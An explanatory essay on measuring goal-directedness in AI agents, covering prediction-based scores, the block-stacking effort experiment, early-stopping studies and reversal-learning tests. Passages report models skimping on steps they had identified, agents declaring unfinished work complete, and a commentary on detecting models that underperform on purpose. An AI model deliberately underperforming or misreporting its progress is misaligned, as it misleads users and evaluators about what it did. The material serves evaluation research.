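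These tests are hard to apply to simple machines. The experimenter has to devalue an outcome for the system itself, which is easy with a hungry rat. A thermostat that keeps heating the house while the family is on holiday may still have a goal, because the warmth has lost its value to the family but the thermostat's set temperature hasn't changed. If someone cuts the wire to the heater, the thermostat keeps switching even though no heat comes, so its behaviour doesn't depend on whether switching works. But it also can't learn, and a test that requires learning measures adaptivity along with goal-directedness. The tests suit a language-model agent better. If a user tells the agent halfway through the task that the trip is off and it still buys the ticket, the ticket's value wasn't guiding it.

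### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict a system's behaviour. An observer taking the physical stance applies physics to the system's parts. One taking the design stance assumes that the system will do what its designers built it to do. One taking the intentional stance treats the system as having beliefs and desires. On Dennett's view, an observer is justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, and there is no further question about whether the system "really" has the goal.

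In a 2016 essay, the computer scientist Rich Sutton defines a goal-seeking system as one that is more usefully understood in terms of its outcomes than its mechanisms. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, a set of notes on the essay, gives the example of a thermostat. A resident can best understand the thermostat as having the goal of maintaining a temperature, but a technician who has come to repair it does better to think about its mechanism.

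This works fairly well for the marble. We can predict where it goes from gravity and the shape of the bowl, and supposing that it wants to be at the bottom doesn't improve the prediction. Hardly anyone could calculate a chess program's next move from its code, but anyone who assumes it is trying to win can predict that it will take an unprotected queen.

An observer can also use goals to predict behaviour in situations they have never seen. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives the example of a rat that sometimes has the goal of reaching a big yellow cheese and a small blue one, and at other times a big yellow cheese and a small pink one. Blending the rat's behaviour in these two situations does not give the right prediction for a rat that wants all three cheeses. The observer has to combine the goals first and then work out what a rational rat would do.

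An observer could attribute a goal to anything. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) points out that one could say a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or even of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A broken thermostat that always produces the same setting could have the goal of producing it. Similarly, if the reward is zero whatever happens, every policy is optimal, so any behaviour fits the hypothesis that a system is maximising this reward. An observer therefore needs a principle for separating meaningful goals from empty ones. Dennett's principle is usefulness, but Abel and colleagues regard the choice of principle as arbitrary and conclude that a system has a goal only relative to a *reference frame*. The frame also includes where the observer draws the system's boundary and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

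Bedau objects to the related view that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in the state it tends towards. If that were true, nothing would have had goals before humans existed, and undiscovered animals would have none now. Caring about a marble doesn't give it a goal either. These are good objections to making goals depend on human interest, but they are weaker against Dennett's view. An undiscovered woodpecker is hunting for grubs in the sense that anyone who found it would predict its behaviour better by assuming so, even if no one ever finds it. The attribution still depends on how else the observer could predict the behaviour, since someone able to calculate the activity of every cell in the woodpecker might not need to assume a goal.

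### Turning predictions into a score

MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it is pursuing a particular goal than by guessing at random. In the mouse example, the calculation has four steps.

1. **Model the situation causally.** The position of the cheese influences which way the mouse moves, and the position and the move together determine whether it gets the cheese.
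2. **Propose a utility function.** This assigns a number to each outcome, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. **Build the least committed policy for each level of success.** Many policies may achieve the same average utility. The observer takes the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one, because it assumes nothing about the mouse beyond how well it does. Covering every level of success lets a clumsy mouse count as wanting the cheese.
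4. **Score the best prediction.** The observer finds the policy from the third step that best predicts what the mouse actually does, and subtracts the accuracy of a prediction that treats every option as equally likely.

The formula is

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ ( log π′(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ], where the sum runs over all the decisions the system makes.

- **π** is the system's actual policy, and **U** is the proposed utility function.
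- **Π_U** is the set of least committed policies from the third step, and **π′** is one of them.
- **π′(d | s)** is the probability that π′ gives to decision d in situation s.
- **n** is the number of options the system has at that decision, so 1/n is the random guess.
- **E_π** is the average over what happens when the system follows its actual policy.
- **log** is the natural logarithm. It is 0 for an event that the policy predicts with certainty, and more negative the less likely the policy considers the event.

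When there is only one decision, a least committed policy chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). β describes how strongly the policy favours the goal. When β is zero, the choice is random, and as β grows, the policy comes closer to always choosing the best option.

A mouse that moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8 has an average utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The least committed policy with this average has β = log 2, or about 0.69, and also moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, so its predictions match the mouse's actual probabilities. The average logarithm of those predictions is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess gives log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

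| What the mouse does | Average utility | Best β | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 1 | infinite | 0.69 |
| Goes towards it 80 per cent of the time | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes towards it 20 per cent of the time | −0.6 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| Never goes towards it | −1 | minus infinite | 0.69 |

The mouse that always goes left is completely predictable, but it scores 0 because assuming it wants cheese doesn't help predict what it does.

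More surprisingly, a mouse that never goes near the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because the third step covers every achievable level of success, including those worse than chance. One of the policies in the set avoids the cheese every time and so predicts this mouse perfectly. MEG measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, and always missing the cheese is as unlikely to happen by accident as always finding it. A mouse needs to keep track of the cheese to do either. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an evaluator who wants the two mice to score differently can make the score negative whenever the system does worse than random. This is the better choice for measuring how well behaviour serves a goal.

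A thermostat can also reach the maximum score. Suppose the room is either cold or warm, the thermostat either heats or doesn't, and the utility is +1 for heating a cold room or leaving a warm one alone, and −1 otherwise. A thermostat that always gets this right follows the only optimal policy. The least committed policy at that level of success is therefore the same policy, so it predicts the thermostat's behaviour with certainty, and the score is 0 − log ½ = 0.69. This is the highest score possible with a single two-way choice, and the same as the perfect mouse's.

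The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and the number of options at each one, because a bigger problem offers more evidence of a goal. A system that makes ten choices among four moves can score up to 10 × log 4, or about 13.9. Even a thermostat has a maximum of 693 if an evaluator models it as making a thousand choices between two options instead of one. The scores of two systems are therefore comparable only if both face the same problem, and a high score does not show how complicated the behaviour is or whether the system is intelligent.

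MacDermott and colleagues also tested MEG on a simulated agent in a small grid, where the agent had to reach a corner without falling off a cliff while wind sometimes pushed it off course. When the agent made a tenth of its moves at random, it scored 2.4 for the goal the researchers had set. When it made half of them at random, it scored 0.2. In another experiment, they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to three, and the best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 16.8. Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of goal-directedness, because many policies would reach it anyway. The researchers then had a program search for the utility function that best explained the behaviour. The score for that function stayed between 32 and 36 however large the goal area was. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so the goal that best fitted its behaviour was to reach only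 those squares, which was narrower than the goal the researchers had set.

### Several goals for the same behaviour

The mouse that always goes left scores 0 for wanting cheese but 0.69 for wanting to end up on the left. In general, an evaluator who can choose the goal after watching a system will always find one that fits. MacDermott and colleagues prevent the most trivial cases by not letting the utility function refer to the system's own actions. Otherwise, an evaluator could find that a language model is strongly directed towards producing exactly the text that it produces, which would mean little. Conversely, if the evaluator never thinks of the goal that a system does have, the system will get a low score.

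Means are also hard to tell apart from ends. If the only way to get the cheese is to reach a certain square, MEG for reaching the square is always at least as high as MEG for getting the cheese. The observer can't tell from this behaviour whether the mouse cares about the cheese or just likes that square.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B as an agent moving through grids towards a goal square. The agent performed perfectly on grids that contained a door and the key to open it. When the door was removed and the useless key was left behind, the agent still reached the goal 98.9 per cent of the time, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. It may have acquired a minor goal of collecting keys, or it may equally have had only the goal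 of reaching the square and wrongly treated the key as useful. A goal combined with a mistaken belief can produce the same behaviour as a different goal combined with a correct belief.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that problems like these prevent anyone from measuring goal-directedness objectively. In some of their examples, nothing the system does affects the outcome. If there is no cheese in the grid, random wandering is as good a way to pursue it as any other. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, a mouse that wants to reach the black hole behaves just like one that doesn't. MEG gives every policy a score of 0 when the system can't affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that every behaviour is then equally goal-directed, and that 0 is also the highest possible score. This is true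 but not very worrying, because a score of 0 in an empty grid means that the test provided no evidence, and the evaluator can add cheese and repeat the test.

Their stronger objection is that no general rule determines how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or anything that relieves its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Each description can be made more specific by adding another condition. An evaluator could offer the mouse cream cheese and then bread, but more than one description would always fit the results.

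Deciding whether a system has a goal is even harder when other agents are involved. Suppose two mice compete for the same cheese and one walks away from it. It may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, the observer has to consider what each mouse expects the other to do, and the causal model then contains loops that MEG can't handle. Methods from game theory can sometimes remove the loops, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

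### Bounds on what behaviour can reveal

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, formalise part of this problem. They ask how well an observer can predict what an AI system will do in a new environment, given a complete record of its behaviour in an old one. They generously assume that the system chooses whatever it believes is best, that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the old environment are correct, and that the observer knows what it is trying to maximise.

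Even then, the record may not be enough to predict what the system will do. In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, for patients whose blood pressure also affects the disease. It knows exactly how well each treatment works in the patients it has seen. It must then treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that agree on everything in the record. In one, B works for 80 per cent of the new patients and A for 20 per cent. In the other, B works for 40 per cent and A for 80 per cent. The AI could be relying on either model, so the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

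They then prove how much an observer can infer from the record. On a scale from −1 to 1, the advantage the AI sees in treatment B must lie between −0.4 and 0.8. This range includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. In other cases the range lies entirely on one side of zero, and the observer can rule out a decision. This is more likely when the new situation was already common in the record, and records from several environments narrow the range further. But if the AI knows only that something has changed, not how, no record is enough to rule out any decision.

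The bounds get wider when the goal is also uncertain. The AI may have learned to pursue its own idea of health, which usually but not always agrees with the measure its makers chose. An observer who knows nothing about how the two are related can conclude nothing about what the AI will do. If a patient who is healthy by the official measure is also healthy by the AI's own at least 90 per cent of the time, the range in the example widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. Some knowledge of the goal is therefore useful even if it isn't exact.

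### What an evaluator can still do

These bounds apply to an observer with a fixed record, but an evaluator can run new tests. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Their depth affects both the light they receive and other conditions, such as the danger from predators. An experimenter can use artificial lights to vary the light independently of those conditions and find out which the plankton are tracking. An evaluator can test the language-model agent in a similar way by moving the key, replacing it with another useless object, or telling the agent clearly that no doors exist. Each test can rule out some of the competing explanations.

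In principle, behavioural experiments can identify an agent's goal completely. But *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that this requires an agent that sees everything relevant, always acts optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, and that language-model agents are unlikely to meet those conditions. Looking at a model's internal states may help to distinguish between goals that fit its behaviour equally well.

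How precisely an evaluator needs to describe a system's goal depends on the purpose of the evaluation, and most purposes don't require a complete description. For example, someone who wants to keep mice out of a kitchen needs to know whether they will come for bread as well as cheese, but not whether they distinguish between kinds of cheddar. Before the test, the evaluator should write down the proposed goal and its main rivals, then see which best predicts the system's behaviour in situations that weren't used to choose the proposed goal.

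Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state the assumptions behind them and apply them only in suitable settings. They propose simulating groups of agents and watching how goal-directed behaviour develops, without first specifying the agents' goals. This might reveal patterns that nobody thought to test for, but it wouldn't give an evaluator a score for a single system.

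Their conclusion that the measurement isn't objective needs qualifying. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but people can still measure it correctly or incorrectly once they have chosen one. Similarly, the mouse's score of 0.19 depends on choosing the cheese as the outcome, but given that choice, the score is not a matter of opinion. The comparison is imperfect because physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, while Abel and colleagues leave even an exact definition of reference frames to future work. Until someone supplies that definition, a score for goal-directedness should always be reported with the goal and set-up that produced it.

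Deciding whether a system has a goal is easiest when the evaluator chooses the goal. A user who asks an agent for the cheapest train to Leeds before noon has specified most of what is uncertain in the mouse example. The agent may have other aims too, but the evaluator can measure how fully it pursues this one, given its capabilities.

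## Measuring how fully a system pursues a goal it is given

A user asks an agent for the cheapest train to Leeds before noon, and the agent books one that costs £20 more than the cheapest. The agent may be unable to compare fares properly, or it may be able to but have stopped after checking one website. An evaluator can't tell which from the price alone, so one who treats the bad booking as weak goal-directedness may be measuring capability instead.

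MEG, the prediction-based score, doesn't separate how fully a system pursues a goal from how capable it is. A mouse that finds the cheese only 80 per cent of the time scores lower than one that always finds it, even if it has a poor sense of smell and is pursuing the cheese as fully as it can. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines goal-directedness more narrowly, as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". "Effort" is a convenient word for this use of capabilities, as long as it doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

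### Comparing a result with what was possible

Everitt and colleagues compare how well a system did with how well it would have done if it had used its capabilities fully. They measure both from the level of random behaviour:

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max over π′ in Π_c of E[R_π′] − E[R_π₀])

- **R** is the return, the total reward on the task, and **E** is its average.
- **π** is the system's actual policy.
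- **π₀** is a policy that chooses every action at random.
- **c** is the system's level of capability on the skills that the task needs.
- **Π_c** is the set of policies open to a system with that level of capability, so the maximum is the best result it could get.

A score of 1 means the system made full use of its capabilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A system that does worse than chance gets a negative score.

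In an invented example, an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two of four blocks, without knowing their exact heights. The blocks are 6, 7, 8 and 9 cm tall, so the best tower is 17 cm and a random pair averages 15 cm. Three agents each build towers that average 16.2 cm.

| Agent | Average tower | Estimated average with full use of capabilities | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good at judging heights | 16.2 cm | 16.8 cm | 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67 |
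| Poor at judging heights | 16.2 cm | 16.2 cm | 1.2 / 1.2 = 1 |
| Misjudged by the evaluator | 16.2 cm | 16.0 cm | 1.2 / 1.0 = 1.2 |

The first agent gained only two-thirds of the advantage over chance that its judgement of heights made possible. The second built identical towers with worse judgement, so it gained all of the advantage available to it. The third agent's score can't be right, because no system can do better on average than the best it is capable of. If the score is above 1 by more than chance would explain, the evaluator has underestimated what the agent can do. The score is also unreliable for weak systems. If full use of an agent's capabilities would raise its average from 15 to only 15.1 cm, a small error in either average can change the score greatly.

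### The block-stacking experiment

It is hard to estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities, because nobody observes this directly. Everitt and colleagues chose tasks that divide into smaller ones, tested each model on the parts, and used the results to calculate how well it should do on the whole task.

One test used a simple text world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could ask to measure any block, but each reading had random noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. If one block is 8 cm tall and another is 9 cm, a single reading of each puts them in the wrong order about 20 per cent of the time. Averaging four readings of each cuts this to about 5 per cent. The instructions explained that readings were noisy and that the model could take as many as it liked.

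The models attempted four composite tasks:

- **Information gathering.** Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height.
- **Cognitive effort.** Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible. The model only has to state its answer.
- **Plan and execute.** Solve the same problem and then build the towers step by step. One action in five goes wrong at random, and one status message in five includes a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
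- **Combined task.** Do all of this without knowing the heights, so that the model has to measure the blocks first.

Five subtasks tested the abilities involved: estimating one block's height, listing possible arrangements, calculating the tower heights in an arrangement, picking the best arrangement from several, and building a specified pair of towers.

1. Take the true heights of the blocks from one of the model's runs.
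2. For each block, draw one of the errors that the model made when estimating a height was its only job, and add it to the true height.
3. Pick the two blocks that now seem tallest, and record the true height of the tower they make.
4. Pick two blocks at random and record the height of that tower as the baseline.

The researchers repeated this 10,000 times for each setting. The simulation for the cognitive-effort task has more steps. Five blocks can form two towers in fifteen ways, and a model may list only ten of them. The simulation generates as many arrangements as the model listed, adds the kind of mistakes the model made in calculating heights, picks the arrangement that looks best, and then adds the kind of mistakes the model made in picking.

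Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model did 30 runs of every task and subtask at each number of blocks. The researchers also tried models trained to reason at length before answering, but these often invented the environment's replies, which made them hard to test systematically. They excluded runs that didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. This occasionally happened with the smaller models, so their scores cover only the runs they completed.

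### What the models left undone

Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Both seemed to fall slightly short on the information-gathering and combined tasks, but the gap was too small for the experiment to rule out a perfect score.

All of the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built its towers without doing so. The towers were not the best available. This is good evidence of low effort, because the model had identified the step it skipped.

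Taking fewer measurements isn't always a fault. In an information-gathering run with four blocks, the same model measured every block once, then took three more readings of each of the two that looked tallest. It averaged 2.5 readings per block and still built the best tower, because it didn't need to know the exact heights of the short ones. Everitt and colleagues accept that fewer measurements would be justified if the models still arranged the blocks optimally, but most didn't.

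The models ranked differently on goal-directedness than on performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building specified towers when that was all they had to do. On the plan-and-execute task they did no better than the other models, so their goal-directedness scores were lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash also made mistakes on this task, but about as many as expected from their subtask results, so their goal-directedness scores were close to 1.

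The ranking by goal-directedness stayed roughly the same across the four tasks. It also broadly matched two simpler measures of persistence. One was whether a model building a tower of up to 15 blocks rebuilt it or gave up after the tower fell partway through. The other was the median number of readings a model took when it only had to estimate a height. The Gemini models were exceptions on the first measure, as was Gemini 1.5 Flash on the second. Everitt and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. The result is promising, but the tasks overlap, so their rankings are not fully independent. The plan-and-execute task contains the cognitive-effort task, and the combined task contains nearly everything. Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks across tens of domains.

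*GDM paper*, a short commentary on the experiment, describes the same scores less pessimistically. It puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95 per cent and GPT-4 above 70 per cent, and concludes that the test is already nearly saturated. If so, the test can't show whether later models are more goal-directed than Claude 3.7. The commentary says the measure could still help detect models that are not trying on an evaluation, including any that underperform on purpose.

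### Whether the gap is really low effort

The scores assume that the subtasks reveal what a model can do. If a model took one careless reading in each of the height subtask and the full task, its errors would be equally large in both, and it would score about 1. The measure detects only a drop in effort from the subtasks to the full task, so it needs the subtasks to demand less goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues find this plausible because the subtasks are shorter, and argue that the gaps they observed support it. Those gaps show that the models used more of their ability on the subtasks than on the full tasks, but they can't show that the models used all of it on the subtasks.

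The assumption can also fail in the other direction and produce a score above 1. A model might put more effort into the larger task, or detect an earlier mistake while working on a later step. The simulation also follows one sensible strategy, whereas the formula is defined using the best policy that the system's capabilities allow. A model that saves its measurements for the tallest-looking blocks might outperform a simulation that treats every block alike.

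A large task might also be harder for reasons unrelated to effort. For example, language models often get worse as the text they have to keep track of grows. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation, which made the text at least as long as in the full task. The models generally did better this way than when they did the full task on their own, so length can't be the whole explanation. However, Gemini 1.5 Flash did get worse in some of the longer conversations.

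A model may also have every skill but combine them badly. *STaD* (2026) found that tests of isolated skills, such as arithmetic with durations, overestimate how well language models use those skills together. It attributes part of the shortfall to unstable integration, such as losing track of intermediate results. In the block experiment, the models' logs nearly always contained the right approach, including measuring before stacking, although the models needed a hint that their first idea for an arrangement might not be the best. Poor integration therefore does not convincingly explain the missing measurements, but it could well explain why GPT-4o built towers perfectly in one test and not in another.

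The goal in the prompt may also compete with goals learned in training. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and a model that stops after one reading may be pursuing those goals. Everitt and colleagues compare this to an animal that weighs food against saving energy. A low score then means that the model didn't fully pursue the goal in the prompt, but it doesn't measure how fully the model pursued other goals. The agent that collected useless keys in a grid may be a similar case. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* suggests that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes overrode its instructions.

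Encouragement might help if low effort is the problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on the information-gathering task when Everitt and colleagues told it to "really go for it", and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". Both effects were clearest with five blocks, but even the encouraged model did far worse than it would have if it had fully used its capabilities. A sentence of encouragement may be a weak way to increase effort, or part of the gap could have another cause.

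In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tried ten such messages on five models no newer than those in the block experiment. Telling a model that a task was meaningless or futile reliably lowered its effort and the quality of its work. Promises, praise and threats had mixed effects, and when they helped, they tended to raise effort more than quality. The effort ratings are indirect, because another language model judged effort from the finished answers. The discouraging messages are also an ambiguous test of motivation. For example, one included the phrase "no point in trying hard", which a cooperative model could reasonably treat as an instruction.

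Even if all these assumptions hold, the method works only for tasks that split cleanly into parts and whose results someone can calculate from those parts. It might work for booking a train, but not for writing a good novel.

### Stopping too early and too late

No one appears to have published a repeat of the block experiment with 2026 agents. Several 2026 studies provide related evidence by examining when newer agents stop working on a task.

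Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, analysed 665 runs in which seven models worked on research-engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. In 66 per cent of the runs, the agent ended the work itself, typically after using about a third of its time. To estimate what the agents lost by stopping early, the researchers compared these runs with others of the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that point but kept going. The runs that kept going gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on average by the deadline.

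This comparison estimates what a model could have achieved and doesn't require dividing the task into parts, so it is useful for tasks that Everitt and colleagues' method can't handle. It is still imperfect, because in the runs that continued, the agent may have had a promising idea left to try. A time limit also doesn't require agents to use all the time. When they stopped, 87 per cent of the agents said the work was complete, which suggests they misjudged how much they could still improve it.

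The study also shows how much persistence can affect a ranking:

| Model | Runs the agent ended itself | Median share of time used | Rank by gain over the time allowed | Rank by gain over the time worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 95% | 1 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 100% | 2 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 63% | 68% | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 64% | 4 | 3 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 51% | 99% | 5 | 7 |
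| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 21% | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% | 7 | 2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 improved fastest while they worked, but they finished last because they stopped so early. Early progress is usually easier, so comparing rates of improvement favours models that stop soon. However, when Zheng and colleagues compared all the models over the same early period, these two still ranked first and third.

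Stopping early can also reflect a lack of ability. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026) attributes 75 per cent of one small model's failures at finding things in images, and 85 per cent of another's, to giving up or answering too soon. It concludes that the models lack the ability to persist after a failed attempt, and it trains them to try again. On that view, persistence is a skill, and the line between ability and effort depends on which skills the evaluator counts as capabilities. An evaluator who counted persistence as a capability would give a high score to a model that always quits early, because the model would be doing as well as its capabilities allow.

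More work doesn't always bring an agent closer to its goal. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) checked every version of the code that agents produced while repairing software. In successful runs by the two models they studied most closely, a median of 35 to 60 per cent of the steps came after the agent had solved the problem. The agents spent most of these steps testing and inspecting the code. Across the models, in 1 to 8 per cent of the runs that reached a correct repair, the agent later broke it and the run ended in failure. Some of the checking was sensible, because the agents couldn't see the official tests and so couldn't be sure they had finished.

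Whether an agent stopped at the right time depends on what it knew. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tests coding agents with faults such as a disk they can't write to. An agent that asks for help before investigating has stopped too early, and one that keeps issuing commands after the evidence shows it needs outside help has stopped too late. Scoring agents by how many steps they take would reward the second agent for persistence that no longer serves the goal.

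### Changing ability and effort separately

An evaluator can also help a system with one particular skill and see whether its behaviour changes. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, did this in a simulated laboratory like the block experiment, but with limited measurements. An agent has 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates, and it can use each one to test a new candidate or re-test an old one. In the main version of the task, simple scripted strategies used between 24 and 38 per cent of their measurements for re-tests. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75 to 94 per cent, GPT-6.1 Sol 44 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 14 per cent. All five ended up with a worse candidate than the simplest script did.

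The three models that re-tested the most did so mainly because they were short of new candidates worth testing, which is a lack of ability rather than excess caution. When Karim and Keon gave them a list of promising candidates they hadn't tried, they re-tested much less, while a summary of their own readings made little difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro re-tested too little, and more thinking didn't fix this. It sometimes produced over 16,000 tokens of reasoning before a single round of measurements, yet in 78 per cent of its runs it chose a candidate that it had measured only once. An agent can evidently reason a lot and check very little, so a single number for effort may hide the problem.

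The reverse test is to increase effort and keep everything else the same. Many recent models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a grid in which fog hid the squares the agent hadn't yet seen. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps needlessly and headed for known dead ends, and the highest reasoning setting didn't help. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, made the same two mistakes. This suggests that the models lacked an ability, because more reasoning should have reduced the mistakes if they had merely been careless.

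The same study tried to separate ability from goal-directedness by decoding the agent's beliefs about the grid from its internal activity. In grids without fog, an average of 58 per cent of the agent's wrong moves would have been right if the grid had matched the decoded map. Many of the mistakes may therefore come from a poor map rather than weak pursuit of the goal. However, the decoded maps were only about 75 per cent accurate, and an inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance.

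A model can perform worse at its highest reasoning setting than at a lower one. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tested models as judges of how well agents carried out tasks on a computer. More reasoning generally improved their judgements, but two of the models became worse at telling whether a step was feasible, apparently because their judgements became too optimistic. How fully a model uses its capabilities can therefore depend on both the setting and the task. An evaluator who tests the subtasks at one setting and the whole task at another will mistake the effect of the setting for a difference in goal-directedness.

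## Testing flexibility

An agent can apply all its ability to a goal and still do badly when something changes. Suppose it books a train to Leeds for the same user every Monday. One week the booking site has a new layout, and the agent should book the train as usual. The next week the user has moved office and needs to get to York, so the agent should stop booking trains to Leeds. The week after that, engineers have closed the line, and the agent should look for a coach. Handling each change requires a different ability, and an agent can have one without the others, though people might call it flexible for handling any of them.

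| Ability | What changes | Example of a test | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | Something that makes no difference to the goal | The same task with new wording or a new layout | Changing behaviour for no good reason |
| Switching | The rule or the goal | Reversal learning, card sorting | Continuing with a response that no longer pays |
| Rerouting | The usual means stops working, but the goal stays the same | A detour or blocked route | Repeating the blocked action, or giving up |

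There is a tension between tolerance and switching. A system that never changes its behaviour is perfectly tolerant but can't switch, so an evaluator who tests only tolerance may give it full marks. A system that reacts to everything can switch but isn't tolerant. *Intelligence involves intensionality* (Zipoli Caiani, 2022) describes flexible behaviour as selecting the relevant features of a situation and ignoring the rest. For example, someone pouring a drink has to notice how much liquid is in the bottle and how much the glass will hold, but can ignore the smell.

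Rerouting resembles plasticity, which Nagel treated as a sign that a system has a goal. In a flexibility test, however, the evaluator already knows the goal.

### Reversal learning

The simplest test of switching has four steps.

1. The experimenter offers a choice between two levers and rewards only the left one.
2. The subject keeps choosing until it reliably picks the left lever.
3. Without any signal, the experimenter starts rewarding only the right lever.
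4. The experimenter counts the subject's errors until it reliably picks the right lever.

A *perseverative error* is continued use of a response or rule that is no longer rewarded. The first error after the reversal shouldn't count as one, because the subject had no way of knowing about the change.

If the correct lever always gives a reward and the other never does, the best strategy is to repeat a rewarded choice and switch after an unrewarded one. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) compared 32 people with three macaques on a task of this kind. People typically switched after one error, while the monkeys adjusted over several trials. On a scale where 0 means following the best strategy exactly, the average deviation was 0.007 for people and 0.134 for the monkeys.

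In other versions, the correct choice is rewarded more often than the others, but not every time. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version with three options and 90 trials, in which the best option changes every 15 trials. One missing reward is weak evidence that the best option has changed. Suppose there are two options, rewarded 80 and 20 per cent of the time, and there is a 1 in 15 chance that they have just swapped. One unrewarded choice raises that chance to 22 per cent, and two in a row raise it to 53 per cent. It is therefore sensible for a subject to wait for a second failure before switching, and an evaluator who counts the wait as perseveration penalises good judgement.

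A subject can pass the two-lever test just by changing its choice after every failure. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) uses a harder version to test whether subjects realise that a whole set of rules has changed. The subject sees one of four made-up words, such as "baf" or "teq", and answers left or right. A correct answer earns $25 or $5, and a wrong one earns nothing. After every 15 to 32 trials, the correct answers for all four words swap without warning. A subject that gets "baf" wrong can infer that the answer for "teq" has changed too, but one that learns each word separately will get "teq" wrong as well. The most informative trial is therefore the first one with a different word after feedback has revealed the swap.

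Zeng and Wang gave the task to people recruited online, to 11 openly available Llama and Qwen models, and to several commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They counted a session as showing inference if the subject did significantly better than chance on these informative trials. People showed inference more often than the models. Commercial models generally showed it more often than open ones, and larger open models more often than smaller ones. The open models showed inference in 16.2 per cent of sessions.

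The comparison probably exaggerates the human advantage. Zeng and Wang excluded 17 of the 58 human sessions because the participants' accuracy was below 80 per cent, but a model only had to do better than chance on the trials just before each swap. A person who relearned every word separately would make about four errors in an average block of 23 or 24 trials, which lowers accuracy to about 83 per cent, so a few other mistakes would have excluded them. The rule may therefore have removed many of the people who didn't infer the swap. The pass mark is also strict. In a session with 12 swaps, a subject has to get at least 10 of the informative trials right, so a model that gets 9 right counts the same as one that guesses.

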